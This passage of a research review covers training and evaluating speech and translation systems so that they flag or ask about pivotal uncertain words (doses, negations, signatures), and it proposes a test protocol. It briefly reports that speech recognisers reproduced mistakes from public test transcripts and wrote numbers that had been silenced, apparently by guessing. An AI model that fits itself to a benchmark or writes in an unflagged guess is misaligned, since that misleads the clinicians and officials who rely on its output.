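In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models with a reward for each token. If xCOMET marked a token as part of an error, its reward depended on the error's severity. This improved translation quality more than scoring each sentence as a whole. The method didn't teach the models to flag anything, but it shows that training can treat a critical error differently from a clumsy phrase.

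xCOMET's labels ignore the reader's decision, and in the test by Popov and colleagues it missed about two-thirds of the serious errors. A translation model learns nothing from an error that its grader overlooks, so "not" should probably have a separate check.

Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, instead trained the checker with reinforcement learning. Their method, ALOPE-RL, teaches a small language model to score a translation from 0 to 100, name the types of error and explain them. They collected 5,000 sentences machine-translated from English into Malayalam, a language of southern India, and trained on 4,000 of them. Three people scored each translation and could add short remarks. One source sentence said that first-class and air-conditioned train travel would cost more, but the translation said only that train tickets would cost more. Two annotators quoted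 the missing words in their remarks.

The model wrote four assessments of each translation, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The best version combined four rewards:

- 30% for closeness to the human score, calculated as 1 − |difference| ÷ 100;
- 30% for choosing the right band of scores;
- 25% for naming the right types of error;
- 15% for using the required format.

ALOPE-RL's scores for the test translations had a rank correlation of 0.571 with people's scores, compared with 0.474 for CometKiwi, an established quality estimation model. But this version of ALOPE-RL had the annotators' remarks in its prompt, which CometKiwi did not. Without such hints, ALOPE-RL's correlation was only 0.241. The lower figure is the relevant one for live use, where nobody would have written remarks yet.

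Even with the remarks, the checker reported errors in about 30 of the 72 translations that had none. The results also imply that it passed about 170 translations as free of errors, when only 42 of them were. It names types of error for a whole sentence, not for single words. Still, the study shows that short comments can be useful training material. They take less work than marking and grading every error, and a comment such as "missing 'not'" contains the information a flag needs.

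### Learning to ask, or to leave a question open

A model that asks for clarification has to learn which question would settle the doubt. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarified version of a question to have only one answer and to keep the original meaning. Adding "the 1967 animated film" to "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" meets both conditions. Asking who voiced Mowgli in that film meets only the first, because it changes the subject. By the same standard, "Your mother's brother or your father's?" is a better question about how to translate "uncle" than "Is he a close relative?", which wouldn't settle which uncle is meant.

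Recorded conversations may contain few examples of people asking for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which one person followed another's instructions for placing blocks. When an instruction such as "the same thing" was ambiguous, people rarely asked about it. They usually went ahead and sometimes had to redo the work. A language model given the same instructions sometimes asked first. Recordings of interpreters would probably be better training material, since interpreters' codes require them to ask, but many hesitate to do so.

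A developer could instead have a second model play the speaker, giving it the intended meaning so that it can answer the translation model's questions. The translation model would lose one point for each question and 100 for each pivotal error left in the final record. This would teach it to ask for repetition only where that helps. The simulated answers would have to include mishearings and "I don't know", or the translation model would learn to rely too much on the replies.

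Training a model to keep an ambiguity open requires references with more than one reading. *VIDA* (2026), a dataset for translating text with the help of pictures, lists the ambiguous words in English captions and their possible translations. Shown without its picture, such a caption could teach a model to write both readings. The lists come from two language models, so someone would have to check them first. Ki and colleagues generate questions to check finished translations, not to train the translator.

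### What stands in the way

No published study appears to have trained a speech or translation system to do the whole task of finding a doubtful word, judging whether a decision depends on it, choosing between asking a question and adding a note, and recording the answer. In speech, researchers have trained recognisers to output nothing and to score words. In translation, they have trained models to avoid severe errors and to rate sentences. The evidence for training models to state their confidence or insert uncertainty markers mid-text comes from work on factual questions and mathematics.

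Those results may not carry over. Guo and colleagues' model was wrong on most of its questions, so it had many errors to learn from. A good speech recogniser may get only one pivotal word in a hundred wrong. If 1.25% of doses are wrong, someone has to check 80,000 doses to collect 1,000 errors. The largest of the three datasets that Chopra and colleagues used has 155,511 training sentences, all English–German, and only 8,937 contain a critical error. Far fewer are likely to involve a dose, a date or a lost "not".

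The most useful recordings are also the hardest to share. Zolkepli published most of his data but kept back 187 clips from aphasia research because only members can access the source. Asylum interviews are even more sensitive, and removing the names from a recording doesn't disguise the voice. A ministry could train a model on its own recordings and publish only the test results, but then other researchers couldn't check the labels.

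Artificial errors are easier to produce, but they can be too easy to spot. Chopra and colleagues' trained detectors did far better on the partly artificial set than on the subtler sentences from 2021. Synthetic speech has a similar weakness. In 33 of 74 languages, Zolkepli's main speech generator produced voices so alike that he describes them as one voice per language. A model could have learned the voice instead of the phrase, so he added speakers in 26 languages.

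For some languages, developers can't check the synthetic speech. Zolkepli excluded nine languages, including Burmese, because the recogniser meant to verify the recordings was too inaccurate. Training for one language can also damage others, and testing only in English can miss the damage. Another Malay version of Whisper matched Whisper large v3 in English, with a word error rate of 3.5%. But in the typical language among the 58 tested, it made more than one error per character, compared with fewer than one per ten characters for large v3.

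Confidence also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on questions like those in its training data, but an average of 0.21 across six other sets. That was still better than the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. In the speech study by Aggarwal and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve was 0.94 on volunteers' recordings like those used in training, but 0.77 on European Parliament speeches, where token probabilities reached 0.74. A hospital or asylum office would therefore need checked recordings of its own speakers before setting a threshold, even if the developer had trained the model for calibration.

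## How the behaviour could be tested

A good test would show whether a system marks or asks about the pivotal words it gets wrong, leaves most of the others alone, and does this for every group of speakers. No published test appears to measure all of that, but researchers have built many of the parts needed for one.

### What existing test sets measure

Ki and colleagues built ContraTICO to develop AskQE. ContraTICO starts from correct translations of English Covid-19 information into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. GPT-4o made eight faulty versions of each translation, each with a different kind of error. In an invented example, given in English for convenience, the correct translation is "Patients with a mild fever should not take aspirin."

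| Planted error | Grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Minor | "a mild fevr" |
| Word order | Minor | "With a mild fever, patients should not take aspirin" |
| Synonym | Minor | "a slight fever" |
| Intensifier | Minor | "a very mild fever" |
| Added detail, same meaning | Minor | "aspirin tablets" |
| Added detail, new meaning | Critical | "aspirin or ibuprofen" |
| Omission | Critical | "should take aspirin" |
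| Alteration | Critical | "should not take paracetamol" |

ContraTICO's grades depend on the kind of error, regardless of what the reader has to decide. An added "very" is always graded minor, even if it leads a nurse to send a patient home. ContraTICO also includes no speech and only covers translation out of English.

*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) has 1,000 manually checked English–German test sentences for detecting critical errors. These sentences are written, as was the text in which Sarti and colleagues planted 13 errors for professional translators to find.

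For speech, Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, present SHALLOW. It gives each transcript four scores, for errors in words, sounds, grammar and meaning. They use "hallucination" broadly, so a dropped "not" counts. The word score is

0.5 × share of words added + 0.3 × share substituted + 0.2 × share missing

SHALLOW scores transcription errors out of 100, with higher scores for worse errors. When a recogniser turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", the word score was only 3.3 because one word in six was missing. The meaning score was 60.8, which reflects the damage much better. But writing "335 cc" for "35 cc" scored 42 for meaning, less than writing "cat" for "cut" (56). SHALLOW works only in English and needs the correct transcript. Jasiński and colleagues add that it classifies errors without testing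 whether a system could detect them in use.

*MondegreensEval* comes closer to testing single pivotal words. It has 190 pairs of phrases that sound almost the same but mean different things, spoken by a synthetic voice with added noise. In the worst case, a mid-sized Whisper model confused 20.5% of the pairs, and larger models were not consistently better. The benchmark measures confusion but gives no credit to a system that detects its uncertainty and asks for clarification.

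Some newer tests give credit for asking clarifying questions, but they use written questions and requests. The existing material lacks speech in languages such as Pashto and Dari, a measure of the harm from getting each word wrong, and a way to reward a useful question about something misheard. The five steps below are a proposal that builds on this material, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

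### Step 1: interviews that differ in one word

The test would use pairs of short scripted interviews that differ only in one pivotal word. In Spanish, for example, one version could include "no lo firmé" ("I didn't sign it") and the other "yo lo firmé" ("I signed it"). The rest of the interview has to suit both answers, or a model could guess the word from context. A system that always writes the more likely sentence will then get one version wrong.

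Some pairs of test recordings could differ only in intonation. *Speech is More Than Words* (2024) pairs recordings of the same words that need different translations, so a system that ignores tone of voice can't get both right.

Speakers of several dialects should record every version. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a test set with recordings of each of its 3,515 sentences from seven dialect regions. Using the same sentences for every region ensures that none does worse simply because its sentences were harder. Testers can then add phone distortion or background noise to copies of the recordings.

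Some interviews should include an interpreter who makes scripted mistakes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had three medical students act out five Spanish–English consultations containing 20 such mistakes. One AI scribe reproduced 11 of them in its notes, and another reproduced 12. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe still recorded it, apparently from the Spanish. A system that processes both languages could therefore flag some of an interpreter's omissions.

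Rabotin and colleagues evaluated only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had transcribed the Spanish incorrectly or discarded it later. Anyone testing flags should save the text and scores from every stage.

### Step 2: sources that leave the answer open

In other recordings, such as one that mentions "my uncle", the system should ask the speaker for clarification. A program plays the speaker and, as in the written test in *When and What to Ask* (2026), reveals only what the system asks for, so a vague question gets no useful answer.

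The test should score the whole exchange. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) does this for written requests, covering whether to ask, what to ask, how to use the reply and when to stop. This matters because a model can fail both by assuming and by asking. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that models that tended to assume were wrong more often, while those that tended to ask prolonged the conversation with poorly chosen questions.

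If the speaker is no longer there to clarify, the system should keep the ambiguity. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) includes the Latin prophecy "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris", in which "never" can apply to returning from war or to dying in it. A translation passes only if it leaves both readings open. A test for asylum records could apply the same rule to the Tamil "kal" and require the translation "[foot / leg]".

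Another useful test item is a recording in which the dose is inaudible. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced the numbers in recordings and checked whether speech recognisers wrote them anyway. On audiobooks, the models with the highest rates wrote the exact number about 40% of the time. Some of these were probably guesses from context. An unflagged guess at a dose should count as a failure even if it is correct.

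### Step 3: clear controls

The controls are recordings in which a careful listener can hear every word and nothing is ambiguous, so a flag on a correct word is a false alarm. They should include rare place names, halting answers and strong accents, as well as "my uncle" after the speaker has mentioned his mother's brother. Every dialect needs its own controls, because otherwise a system could appear to protect speakers of one dialect by flagging everything they say.

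Ten hours of controls would be a reasonable start. A system that raised 100 flags in that time would have a true rate of roughly 8 to 12 an hour.

### Step 4: scoring

To compare systems fairly, testers should allow each the same number of flags. They could set each system's threshold to produce ten questions an hour on the controls, then use that threshold for the minimal pairs. Silent notes interrupt nobody, so they could have a separate, higher limit.

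WMT used a similar method in its 2022 competition on critical errors. It measured recall when a system flagged a fixed share of sentences (5.5% for English–German). An hourly limit is more useful for interviews because an officer would know how often to expect an interruption.

The main score is recall on pivotal words at that limit. A second score adds up the losses:

total loss = losses from errors left in the final record + cost of the questions

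Ellis and colleagues weighted mistakes similarly when they tuned a language model to grade transcription errors. The model lost 1.2 points for calling a serious error harmless, and less for smaller misjudgements.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) also deducted points for asking. Their participants saw machine translations of French speech and could request a professional translation of any sentence. A program then answered a question using the resulting text. For a four-sentence passage, a right answer earned 12 points with no requests, 9 with one and 6 with two. Participants lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. A participant who missed such an error therefore scored 15 points less than one who requested the one sentence needed, which is five times the 3 points lost by making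 an unnecessary request. A test in which the pivotal word is a dose should use a much higher ratio.

Testers should also report both scores for the worst-served group of speakers, which they have to identify separately for each system. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest word error rate of any age group with one Whisper model, but the lowest with models from the Qwen3 family.

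### One pair from audio to score

Suppose the controls show that a system's threshold is 2% doubt, and the scoring deducts 1 point for a question and 100 for a wrong answer about the signature. Speakers from dialect groups A and B record both versions of the Spanish sentence.

In A's recording of "no lo firmé", noise covers the first word. The recogniser gives 0.55 to "yo" and 0.43 to "no", so it writes "yo". The translation model then gives 0.99 to "I signed it", but the system has kept the recogniser's 45% uncertainty about "yo", so it asks in Spanish, "Did you sign it or not?" The speaker says no, and the system corrects the record. With B's pronunciation, the recogniser makes the same mistake but gives "yo" a probability close to 1.

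| Group | Words spoken | First translation | Doubt | Question? | Final record | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "No lo firmé" | "I signed it" | 45% | Yes | "I didn't sign it" | 1 |
| A | "Yo lo firmé" | "I signed it" | 1% | No | "I signed it" | 0 |
| B | "No lo firmé" | "I signed it" | 1% | No | "I signed it" | 100 |
| B | "Yo lo firmé" | "I signed it" | 1% | No | "I signed it" | 0 |

The system flagged one of its two errors, so recall is 50% overall, 100% for group A and 0% for group B. The total loss is 101, compared with 200 for the same system without flags.

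Asking about all four recordings would have lost only 4 points, which compares well with flagging nothing because half of them contained an error. The loss score should therefore use a realistic error rate. If only one pivotal word in 100 were wrong, asking about every word would lose as many points as flagging nothing.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a system flags every one of n pivotal errors. The upper limit on its true miss rate p, with 95% confidence, comes from

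(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the system misses none of 300 errors, the test supports a miss rate below about 1%. If it misses none of 60, the test supports only a rate below about 5%. If it misses 30 of 300, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

These figures are numbers of errors, so the test needs many more recordings. With 100 minimal pairs, seven dialects and three sound conditions, there are 4,200 recordings. If the system gets the pivotal word wrong in 10% of them, that makes 420 errors, or 60 per dialect. Even if the system flagged every error, the result would support only the 5% limit for each dialect. Reaching 1% would take about 500 pairs.

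Both limits assume that the errors are independent, but one person's errors tend to be alike. If 300 errors come from ten people, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between errors by the same person, they provide only about as much information as 77 independent errors. It is therefore better to recruit more speakers than to have a few speakers record more sentences.

Chance also makes the worst-scoring dialect look worse than it is. If all seven dialects had a true miss rate of 10% and 60 errors each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 15%. Testers should repeat the measurement on new speakers before concluding that a system fails one dialect.

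An accurate recogniser makes few errors on which to test its flags, so testers can instead count unflagged errors as a share of all pivotal words. If they find none in 3,000 pivotal words, the rate of unflagged errors is below about 0.1%, however few errors the system made.

### Step 5: a trial with people who decide

In the last step, officials or clinicians would use the system's output to decide, for example, whether a witness admitted signing a document or what dose a patient takes. The script supplies the right answer. Researchers would randomly assign them to text without flags, text with the system's flags, or text with the same number of flags on randomly chosen words. The third group would show whether any benefit comes from marking the right words or just from making people read more carefully.

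Some officers should also interview actors live, because reading a transcript can't show whether an officer would ask a suggested question. The trial should record how credible participants find the speaker, as well as wrong decisions and time, since flags might also affect credibility.

Participants in Han and colleagues' study got better at spotting bad translations with practice, especially if they knew some French. A trial should therefore vary the order of the cases, or researchers could mistake the effect of practice for a benefit of flags. Highlighting errors made participants more accurate but also encouraged them to rely too much on the highlights. Some cases should therefore contain an error that the system has missed.

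A trial needs about 200 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 10%. It needs about 2,300 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. Most trials will therefore have to include more errors than real files do, which may make participants unusually alert. In Han and colleagues' study, 11 of the 16 passages contained an error that led to a wrong answer.

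### Checks on real recordings

Once a system is in use, an office should draw a random sample of recordings, whether or not they contain flags. Checking only flagged passages would reveal false alarms but not missed errors. A second interpreter, who hasn't seen the first translation, would work from the audio, and a third would settle any differences. The office could then count the errors on pivotal words and how many of them the system had flagged.

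Existing comparisons with interpreters include *Evaluating LingualAI*, which tested real-time AI translation against certified interpreters. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* warns that a wrong dose, an omitted duration or a missing "intermittent" can mislead a doctor. These details would be a good start for a checklist.

Field checks take a lot of work because errors are rare. Suppose an office checks 300 ten-minute stretches with 20 pivotal words in each. If 0.5% of those words are wrong, the sample contains about 30 errors. Even if the system flagged all of them, the office could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10%. The forensic guideline is one hour of work per minute of audio, so the check would take 3,000 hours. It would be much quicker to have the second interpreter verify only the facts that the decision depends on.

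The office also has to keep the audio, at least for the sampled cases, and repeat the checks regularly. Rabotin and colleagues warn that vendors often update their models without announcing it, so one month's result may not apply to the system in use the next month.

### Objections to the test

Scripted speech is cleaner than real interviews, in which people hesitate, interrupt each other or cry. Giving actors a set of facts to convey, and scripting only the pivotal sentence, would make the recordings more natural. The recogniser makes its own mistakes on the pairs, which avoids the problem that planted errors can be too easy to spot, as in the tests by Chopra and colleagues. HALAS shows that people can label errors in real speech, but its earnings calls are a poor substitute for asylum interviews. If a system does well in the laboratory and badly in field checks, the field checks should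 count for more.

Models may also have learned the quirks of public test sets. Lebryk and colleagues examined recordings from the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain mistakes. Of 11 openly available speech recognisers, the six with the lowest word error rates reproduced 18% to 30% of those mistakes, even though the audio contradicted them, while the less accurate models reproduced at most 10%. The effect often weakened with voices from outside the test set. In the Swiss German case, one published system had been trained on a test set.

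An independent body should therefore keep the minimal pairs private, run the systems on them, and regularly add new speakers. Secrecy makes the labels harder for outsiders to check, so the body should publish sample pairs and let a few outside experts inspect the rest.

Experts disagree about which errors matter, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual annotators whether each of 40 translations was safe to share. The annotators' agreement was 0.449, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then chose 20 translations with high agreement for their experiment, which left out the most disputed cases. In Ellis and colleagues' study, two clinicians gave the same grade to 79% of transcription errors, but corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.54. Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact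 or a minimal one, so they agreed more about the serious errors.

An interpreter, a decision-maker and someone who represents applicants or patients could remove some of this disagreement by listing the questions that the decision depends on before anyone sees a transcript. The list would largely settle which words are pivotal. The three may still disagree about how much harm each error does, so testers should calculate each system's total loss using each person's values. If the same system has the lowest loss all three times, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the testers should publish all three results and leave the disputed words in the test.
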